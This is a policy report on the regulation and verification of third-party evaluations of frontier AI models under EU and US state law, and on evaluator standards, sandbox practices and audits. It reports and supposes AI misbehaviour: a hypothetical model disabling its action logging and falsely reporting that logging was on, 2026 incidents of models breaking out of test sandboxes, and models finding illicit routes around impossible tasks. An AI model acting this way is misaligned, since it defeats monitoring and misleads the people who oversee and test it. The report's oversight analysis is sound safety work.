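The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These developers have had to evaluate their models and report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, the date given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

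The detailed rules on outside evaluation are in the voluntary Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to have qualified outsiders test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. During the drafting, the European think tank interface recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search.

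The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as having a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply. But the Act reserves this presumption for those who follow future European standards.

By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The report must include:

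- every evaluation result relevant to understanding systemic risk, and how the evaluators ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects how a risk should be understood
- the access and resources that outside evaluators had, and why the developer chose them
- any available reports by those evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

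The AI Office should therefore receive much of what the Audit Cards survey found missing from public reports, such as how developers chose their evaluators. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code has no exemption for inconclusive results. Apollo's unfinished work on Claude Opus 4.6 would probably belong in a Model Report, because a result can be relevant to a risk before anyone has confirmed it. But the developer is the first to judge which results are relevant, and the AI Office can't easily challenge the omission of a result it doesn't know about.

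The Code also limits how long a developer can keep some evaluators from publishing their findings, normally to 30 business days after the developer learns of them. This rule is in the section on monitoring after release, so it does not clearly apply to contracts for testing unreleased models, which have often given developers a veto over publication.

A developer must report a serious incident within a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or that it is reasonably likely to have been. An incident can qualify even if it happens before release, since *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya,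 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A near miss has no separate deadline, but the developer may have to update its Model Report.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar in scope. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

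California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can fulfil this duty. One sentence about Calder in Larkfield's system card might therefore satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators. The law does not require Larkfield to publish Calder's report.

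A draft of California's law would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Neither California's final law nor New York's kept this requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when a developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion.

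The definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Without that exclusion, developers would have to report every successful test for deception as an emergency. However, the exclusion also means that some of the most worrying results are not reportable incidents.

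If a developer redacts a document that New York's Act requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule does not cover a developer's cuts to an evaluator's own report.

Illinois has gone furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to Carahsoft, a technology reseller.

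Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of compliance with the rules on the developer's safety framework, its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. On this narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules and does not have to test a model.

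Illinois comes closest to putting a duty on outside evaluators, because its auditors must follow professional standards and produce a report. In California, two 2025 bills also covered outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that state-designated private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct.

### What a regulator can demand

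The European Commission has the clearest powers to obtain information beyond what a report contains. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require information from a developer, and incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If Larkfield holds Calder's full report, the Commission can probably obtain it this way. The AI Office can also evaluate the model under *Article 92* (European Commission) when the information is insufficient or when investigating a systemic risk.

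*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what access the European Commission can demand for these evaluations. This access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the Commission's testers did. Evaluators working under contract have had to negotiate for much more limited access.

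These requests go to the developer, but Calder may be the only one with the complete transcripts. The Code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. This protects the test questions, but it means Larkfield may have few transcripts to hand over. The AI Office can ask for more samples than the original five, but Larkfield would then need Calder's cooperation to provide them. The Commission can't use Articles 91 and 92 to demand the transcripts from Calder directly.

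The Commission can appoint independent experts to conduct its own evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence from the industry.

The state laws rely on reports from developers and on enforcement by attorneys general. An attorney general who sued a developer could probably also obtain documents from its evaluators through the ordinary court process, but would first need grounds to sue.

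### What a deployer is entitled to

European law distinguishes between a company that builds a model into its own product, called a downstream provider, and one that uses a finished product. If the bank builds its own customer-service assistant on Wren, it is a downstream provider, and Larkfield owes it technical documentation. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. If the bank buys a finished assistant, it has to rely on the seller for information.

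The documentation must help the bank integrate Wren and understand what it can and can't do. The AI Act requires it to include acceptable uses, technical requirements and information about training data, but not evaluation results or an evaluator's report. A serious known fault might have to appear as a limitation of the model, but an unconfirmed fault could easily be left out.

A downstream provider, such as a bank, can complain to the AI Office if it thinks a developer has broken the rules, but it is unlikely to complain about a finding it doesn't know about. If the Commission opens proceedings after a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

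The bank may also have its own reporting duties. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as a system that decides who gets a loan. These incidents come under a different article of the Act from those reported by model developers. If the bank's system caused serious harm, the bank might have to report the incident without ever having learned what Larkfield's evaluators found.

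The three state laws give deployers no special access. Deployers can read what developers publish, which will include redacted Illinois audits from 2028 onward. New York's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year, starting in 2028. A deployer that wants prompt notice of new findings therefore has to negotiate for it in its contract.

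### A finding two days before release

Suppose Larkfield plans to release Wren on a Thursday in March 2027. Larkfield is large enough to come under all three state laws and has signed the European Code. On the Tuesday before the release, Calder notices that in two runs Wren switched off the program that logged its actions and then reported that logging was on. The tests were meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. Calder can't tell whether Wren deceived anyone or the logging software was faulty, and needs two weeks to find out.

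None of these laws requires Calder to tell Larkfield, so whether it does depends on its contract and its own judgement. Suppose Calder tells Larkfield on Tuesday afternoon.

Larkfield has no serious incident to report under the European Code, because nothing outside the test was harmed. Before it releases Wren, it must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Loss of control over a model is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. If Calder's result is relevant to that risk, the Model Report must include the result even though it is unconfirmed.

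The AI Office may not see the details before the public can use Wren. If the AI Office considers Larkfield to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days after release. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the outside evaluators' input affected the decision to release Wren. Larkfield can leave the evaluation results, transcripts and Calder's report for the full version. If Calder later confirms the deception, Larkfield may have to update its justification "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

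New York's exclusion for deception tests probably doesn't apply, since Calder didn't design the tests to elicit deception. But Larkfield could argue that Wren interfered with Calder's monitoring, not Larkfield's, and that two ambiguous runs don't show materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkfield would probably not have to report an incident on Tuesday. Even if it already had grounds to reasonably believe one had occurred, New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on Friday afternoon, the day after release. Illinois would also allow 72 hours, and California 15 days.

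Larkfield must also publish reports at release. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so it would be risky for Larkfield to write that outside testing had found no sign of deception. A short summary that left out the two runs would be easier to defend. The first Illinois audit would come no earlier than 2028, and the White House accord would set no deadline for Larkfield.

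On Thursday, the bank receives the system card and technical documentation. These documents probably name Calder and summarise its hacking results, but no law clearly requires them to mention the logging. Even if Larkfield had reported the behaviour to New York on Wednesday, the bank would have had no right to see the report.

### Duties that begin with knowledge

Incident-reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they do little to make developers look for incidents. For example, the January 2026 break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed in Anthropic's transcripts until August. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have started in August, and Anthropic could have met it by reporting the break-in about seven months after it happened.

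Late communication between companies can also delay the start of reporting deadlines. If Larkfield's contract required Calder to hold unconfirmed findings until its final report, Larkfield would learn of the logging problem two weeks later. Its deadlines would start only then, even though Calder already knew, because they depend on what Larkfield knows.

Incident rules can raise r and p in the earlier formula, the chances that people report a detected problem and pass it on, but they don't raise d, the chance of detecting it. The European Code also requires developers to look for problems, by carrying out open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and monitoring their models after release. It lists detailed inspection of transcripts as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, but doesn't set a minimum share to read. It also requires "adequate" access for evaluators, which researchers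 have tried to define more precisely by proposing levels of access.

American developers must publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. In New York, they must also follow it, so a developer that promises thorough outside testing can be fined for not providing it. This requirement places few obligations on a developer whose framework promises little outside testing.

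### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until they take effect in January 2027. California's law has applied since January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking its reporting rules.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its first step is usually an information request, which does not by itself mean that it suspects a violation. Developers must get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. The Commission must protect business secrets in its files, so the public may learn little from the early requests and answers.

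These texts set out what developers must do but don't show whether they do it. A bank comparing suppliers couldn't tell whether a developer had sent the AI Office a thorough Model Report or a thin one, because the full reports are not public. Penalties won't necessarily ensure compliance. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

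### Should the duties be wider?

A stricter law could require evaluators to send serious findings, including unconfirmed ones, directly to a regulator, and require developers to tell deployers. Regulators would then not have to rely on developers for the results. The law would also help evaluators who fear losing access, since a developer could hardly blame Calder for a report the law required. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls California's law foundational but limited, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

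Protecting people who report problems is a more modest step. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers in Illinois must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The drafters of the European safety rules wanted the AI Office to have a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. New York's office must accept incident reports from the public, which could include evaluators, but this does little for Calder if its confidentiality agreement forbids reporting.

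One objection is that reporting would take time and money. Evaluators with a few days before a release would have to spend some of them on paperwork, and small organisations might need lawyers to decide what counts as serious. Regulators would also have to read the reports, and the European drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff even under the present rules. If many of the findings were ambiguous, regulators could miss the important ones.

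Every additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak. A description of how a model defeated its monitoring could help attackers, and thousands of deployers can't all keep it secret. This is a stronger reason not to send transcripts to every deployer than to withhold them from one regulator with secure systems. Deployers could instead receive a short warning that leaves out the method and says only that an evaluator saw possible interference with logging.

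The most serious objection to wider reporting duties is that they could discourage developers from looking for problems. If every odd result had to be reported to the government, a developer might prefer narrower tests or evaluators who read fewer transcripts. In the earlier illustration, 70% of problems were detected, 90% of those were reported and 80% of those were passed on, so about half of all problems reached the reader. If a new law ensured that every detected problem was reported and passed on, more problems would reach the reader unless detection fell to about 50%. But developers can fix only the problems that someone finds, so even a smaller fall in detection could leave models less safe.

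A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to look for problems, which could set a minimum time for outside testing or a minimum share of transcripts to read. Lawmakers could also treat early reports leniently. The European Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and New York lets developers amend their first reports. Extending both protections to unconfirmed test results would give Larkfield less reason to wait two weeks for Calder's answer before telling anyone.

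## Standards and audits that would check what is now assumed

A law that required evaluators to look harder for problems would need a definition of a thorough evaluation. Evaluators, government institutes and developers have begun to write such definitions, and each definition addresses different assumptions. Some of these organizations say they already follow such definitions, but the most demanding schemes are still proposals.

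### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, aims to set "minimum operating conditions" for evaluators' work, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. SecureBio describes its own practice under five headings from the standard. It calls these key examples, so AEF-1 may include other requirements.

The first heading is access and resources. Without this information, readers would assume that the evaluator saw enough of the model to find a problem. SecureBio tests a copy as close as possible to the version customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It names the configurations it had access to, and states in its public report if that access was too limited. Calder could have followed the same rule by naming the copy of Wren it tested, but it couldn't have proved that customers received the same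 copy.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of running the tests and takes no money from others. To address conflicts of interest, it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. Payment never depends on the results, and no AI developer has organisational or financial control over SecureBio's research. None of the seven outside reports in the Audit Cards survey disclosed how the evaluators were paid, so this disclosure alone would be an improvement.

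Under the third heading, analytic autonomy, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its own reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction.

SecureBio's rules on methods and results commit it to listing the tests it ran, the software and tools it used, the scores, and how long it had access to the model. If it had too little access or time, it explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. In future it will also disclose which tests are private, which are shared with collaborators, and which are public and so may be in a model's training data.

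The last heading covers sensitive information. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause harm, as well as protected intellectual property. It identifies the first kind by using a set of biology requests that models should refuse or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. Developers may not redact results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

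That rule is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's contract in the first of Anthropic's access tiers, which requires Anthropic's approval of the report. SecureBio may see no conflict, because it applies these principles to tests of models and its current work for Anthropic is a review of a risk report chapter. But a standard for evaluators binds only those who adopt it. A developer can still offer terms that give it more control, and the evaluator must then accept them or turn down the work.

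SecureBio has added some checks of its own. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees, and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them before. SecureBio also puts "canary strings", distinctive sequences of characters, in its tests. If one turns up elsewhere, SecureBio knows that a test has leaked. It publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion.

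All of this is SecureBio's description of itself. SecureBio mentions no outside inspection, so its compliance with AEF-1 is self-attested, though readers can compare its published reports with its promises.

### Guidance from government institutes

Anyone who relies on a score also assumes that the marking was right, that the model solved the tasks honestly, and that the evaluator didn't keep adjusting the test until the result looked good. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, addressed these assumptions in *Best Practice*, its first guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers.

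The institutes recommend that people also mark a representative sample, to measure how often the automatic marker is wrong. To catch cheating, they suggest cutting off the internet where a task doesn't need it and using AI models to scan the transcripts, with people checking a sample of the results. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the model that marked it, and record the version, provider, settings and code, because nobody can recheck a score later without them.

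Their answer to repeated adjustment is to divide the tasks into three groups with no overlap. The evaluator experiments on perhaps two to five tasks, then adjusts prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total. The remaining 20–30% stay unseen until the settings are final, and only they count towards the reported score.

Scoring only the tasks kept back makes the result more trustworthy but less precise. If Calder had kept back ten of its 40 tasks and Wren had solved three of them, the 95% confidence interval for Wren's success rate would run from about 11% to 60%. With twelve successes in 40, it would run from about 18% to 45%. The institutes call their percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks would lose little precision by following it.

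Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, since a faulty setup can make a model perform worse than it should. But an evaluator who adjusted a test until it matched the developer's score would not be confirming that score, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists confirming a developer's claims among the purposes of third-party assessment.

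The institutes advise evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and those with odd outputs. Even if Calder had followed this advice, it might have missed Wren's download if that run had ended in an ordinary pass. A scan for cheating would have been more likely to catch it.

UK AISI expects that agreement among the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. But the guidance leaves out much of the work that matters most for safety: tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also suit tests of AI agents, but the institutes refer evaluators elsewhere for advice on configuring sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In Anthropic's incidents, a badly configured environment connected Claude to the internet.

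*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion guide from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), applies to evaluations of every kind. It lists five things every report should contain: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer or deployer.

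A model with a higher score is not necessarily better, although readers often assume it is. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED recommends that evaluators include such an interval in almost every report and disclose how far people checked any automatic marking.

ISED recommends that evaluators be open by default but withhold three kinds of material: dangerous content, methods of defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. Evaluators can still explain how they built and validated a secret test, and may be able to publish invented sample questions. According to ISED, evaluators need to withhold a large part of a test to protect it, because developers can generate new training material from any part that becomes public.

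Under the guide, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive details, and developers or "system owners" may need to know the specific weaknesses. A bank that built its own assistant on Wren could argue that it belongs in the last group, but one that bought a finished assistant would probably get the public version. ISED doesn't ask evaluators to disclose a developer's cuts, a serious omission because contracts often allow them.

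UK AISI reports that members of the network left open what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook calls for disclosing the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention payment or redactions, both of which SecureBio discloses.

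### Testing the test environment

Better reporting would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because Anthropic and Irregular would have reported in good faith that the machines were offline. On August 31, Anthropic published practices for test environments. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them.

By default, a hacking test should run in a sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this setup before every evaluation, since it may have changed since the last check.

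Trying to load a web page from inside a sandbox would reveal an open connection but not a hidden flaw. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a vulnerability nobody knew about. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model would be told to stop and report if it succeeds. People would supervise closely, and the exercise would take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

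Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because a single evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If a model failed all 300 independent attempts, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its success rate at 1%, which is still compatible with ten escapes in the next thousand attempts. A more capable model would also need a new trial.

Evaluators should confirm before a run that the task can be solved. Anthropic warns that a model facing an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it, as several models did in the incidents. Every prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions, and state limits as instructions rather than facts. If the internet connection is open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" is still clear, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

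The last practice is live monitoring, in which a program or AI model given the limits of the exercise tracks the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the tested model exceeds those limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Stopping the run protects outsiders, but the evaluator then doesn't learn what the model would have done next. A fair report would give the number of runs that ended this way, because they may be the most worrying.

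Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests with these practices in place and says it follows them internally. In its own recent tests, it found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach forbidden systems. It did find several faulty configurations that models had exploited, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. It had also added a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

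These are valuable checks, but the public knows of them only through Anthropic. In its August post, Anthropic describes asking partners for their commitment but doesn't describe inspecting them. OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to outside tests, including isolation, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a run, and how partners should report incidents. Irregular has promised a white paper, but it is unclear whether the paper has appeared.

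### Levels of access and levels of assurance

An evaluator can follow all of these practices and still see very little of the model. In January 2026, two groups of researchers each proposed a scale, one for how much an evaluator saw and the other for how far readers can rely on the conclusion. The scales have similar names, but an evaluator with the third level of access has not necessarily provided the third level of assurance.

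The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Expanding External Access* divides access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which the researchers believe match the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the standards to change. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a still larger change or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

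*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of a developer's safety and security. It recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for the most capable AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The last column of the table is inferred from the level definitions.

| Level | What it involves | What it still leaves on trust |
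|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking the model questions and reading its outputs, with minimal information about it | How the developer trained the model, and whether its inner workings would tell a different story |
| AL2 | A limited view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model gives each word, with substantial information | What the model could do after further training, and much of the developer's information |
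| AL3 | Full access to the inner workings, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | Whether the information is complete, and whether customers get the same model |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mostly about one system | Much of what the company tells the auditor, and its practices elsewhere |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a view of risks across the company | Statements the auditor still can't test, though fewer of them |
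| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2, but not yet feasible | That the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company, but not yet feasible | The auditor's own skill and honesty |

An evaluator with AL1 access can only collect answers, so a clean result may miss a dangerous ability that the model doesn't show in any of them. With AL3, the evaluator could also train the model to try harder, or examine what happens inside it while it answers. But even AL3 covers only the model. A company could give evaluators everything they asked for and still run its internal AI agents with poor monitoring, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety.

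METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as interviews with staff and access to internal data. But it was not an audit against an agreed standard, and nobody has confirmed that it reached any assurance level.

### Which assumptions anyone checks

Access to a model before release, however extensive, cannot establish what customers receive afterwards. An evaluator with a copy of the model's weights could calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. But evaluators and customers usually use a commercial model through the developer's servers, so neither can calculate its fingerprint.

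Calder could instead repeat its 40 tasks on the public version of Wren. If Wren again solved about 12, that would be some evidence that this was the model Calder had tested, but not proof, since two different models can get the same score. If it solved only three, something would probably have changed. The cause might be a different model, new safeguards or a fault in the way the provider runs it.

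Even a perfect match would go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an update can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors attach conditions to each finding, monitor the public service automatically, and withdraw the finding once the conditions no longer hold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator listed. Under that rule, a test of Wren would not support any conclusion about the bank's customer-service assistant, which adds its own data, tools and users.

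The table sets out the checks for this and other common assumptions.

| Assumption | Check | Who is known to do it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Compare fingerprints, or repeat some tests after release | SecureBio asks for a near-final copy and names it. No evaluator is known to make the comparison routinely |
| The environment is isolated | Try to connect to the internet, then have a model try to escape | Anthropic says that it and its partners do so for hacking tests |
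| Somebody read all the transcripts | Record who or what reviewed each one, and plant known faults to see how many go unnoticed | Only in part. Anthropic searched 481 million with software, and METR tested one of its monitors on artificial cases |
| The system card reports the result fairly | Let the evaluator approve the wording or publish its own report | SecureBio publishes its own reports, and Apollo Research endorsed its summary in the Claude Opus 4.6 card |
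| The model earned its score honestly | Scan for cheating, and compare scores on private and shared tasks | METR looks for cheating, and SecureBio compares the scores |
| The developer's answers are true | Interview staff and inspect internal records | METR, in part, at Anthropic |
| The evaluator kept to its own standard | Have an outsider inspect finished evaluations | Nobody is known to do this for AEF-1 |

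The practices in the right-hand column come from a few organisations, mostly describing their own work. They show that a check is possible but give little indication of how many evaluations include it. Transcript review is the clearest example. Anthropic, one of the best-resourced developers in the world, admitted in August that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so it was wrong to assume before July that somebody had read them all.

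### What the checks would cost

People cannot read every transcript. In Anthropic's second search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 770 working years to read them. Software has to do most of the reading, so it is useful for an evaluator to know how much the software misses.

The other checks require very different amounts of staff time. Letting an evaluator approve one paragraph of a system card takes the developer about an hour. Repeating a few tests after release takes a little more. Deep access takes far more, because the developer must find experienced staff to set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators. *Expanding External Access* suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and adds that common standards would shorten the negotiations.

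Evaluators also need funding, and an article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small for the demand. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. A common fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer's approval. But the Forum represents the developers, so someone else would need to decide which evaluators get the money.

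Security is a stronger objection to deep access than cost. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They identify seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that outlasts the evaluation. They rate each risk for six types of access and assign the precautions to developers, evaluators or both. Google supported the work, and companies have an interest in stressing these risks, but the experts also included professional model evaluators.

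Some of the risks come from the same information that improves a test. For example, the word probabilities available at AL2 make measurements more precise, but an evaluator could also use them to work out a model's size and design. Researchers are developing ways to analyse a model or its training data without exposing them, but these tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

A developer reveals no secrets by testing whether a machine is offline, disclosing who paid for an evaluation, or letting the evaluator correct a misleading summary, so security is not a good reason to refuse these simpler checks. Developers could adopt all three now, without waiting for an agreement on white-box access or a new profession of auditors.

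### Who checks the auditor

AI auditing needs more people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that organisations pool their specialists, since few have experts in all of evaluation, security and company governance. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. That would protect auditors' independence but make the shortage worse, because many people with the right experience work for developers. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which leaves little time to train others.

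Rapid growth could also bring in auditors who approve whatever they see. The paper proposes an accreditation programme with different grades and specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would be a nonprofit. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation.

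American states have started with simpler measures. Kalkar and colleagues use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed body that assesses AI systems against set criteria. They report that in September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state designate such organisations if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer or deployer has to hire one. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In May, Connecticut set up a pilot that lets it choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

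Designation and registration test whether an organisation looks competent. They wouldn't by themselves catch a competent organisation that misread a transcript or gave in to a client. To catch those failures, an oversight body would have to pick finished evaluations at random, obtain the transcripts, and repeat part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes close to this in recommending that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits and publish the results.

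Many of the people who wrote these proposals would be subject to them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. They know well where evaluations go wrong, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet. Kalkar and colleagues, who also work for evaluation organisations, worry that evaluators who work inside AI companies, on the companies' terms, will come to treat evaluation as a service to developers. They think a public authority should decide which uses of AI need an independent check. The same model might, for example, need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.
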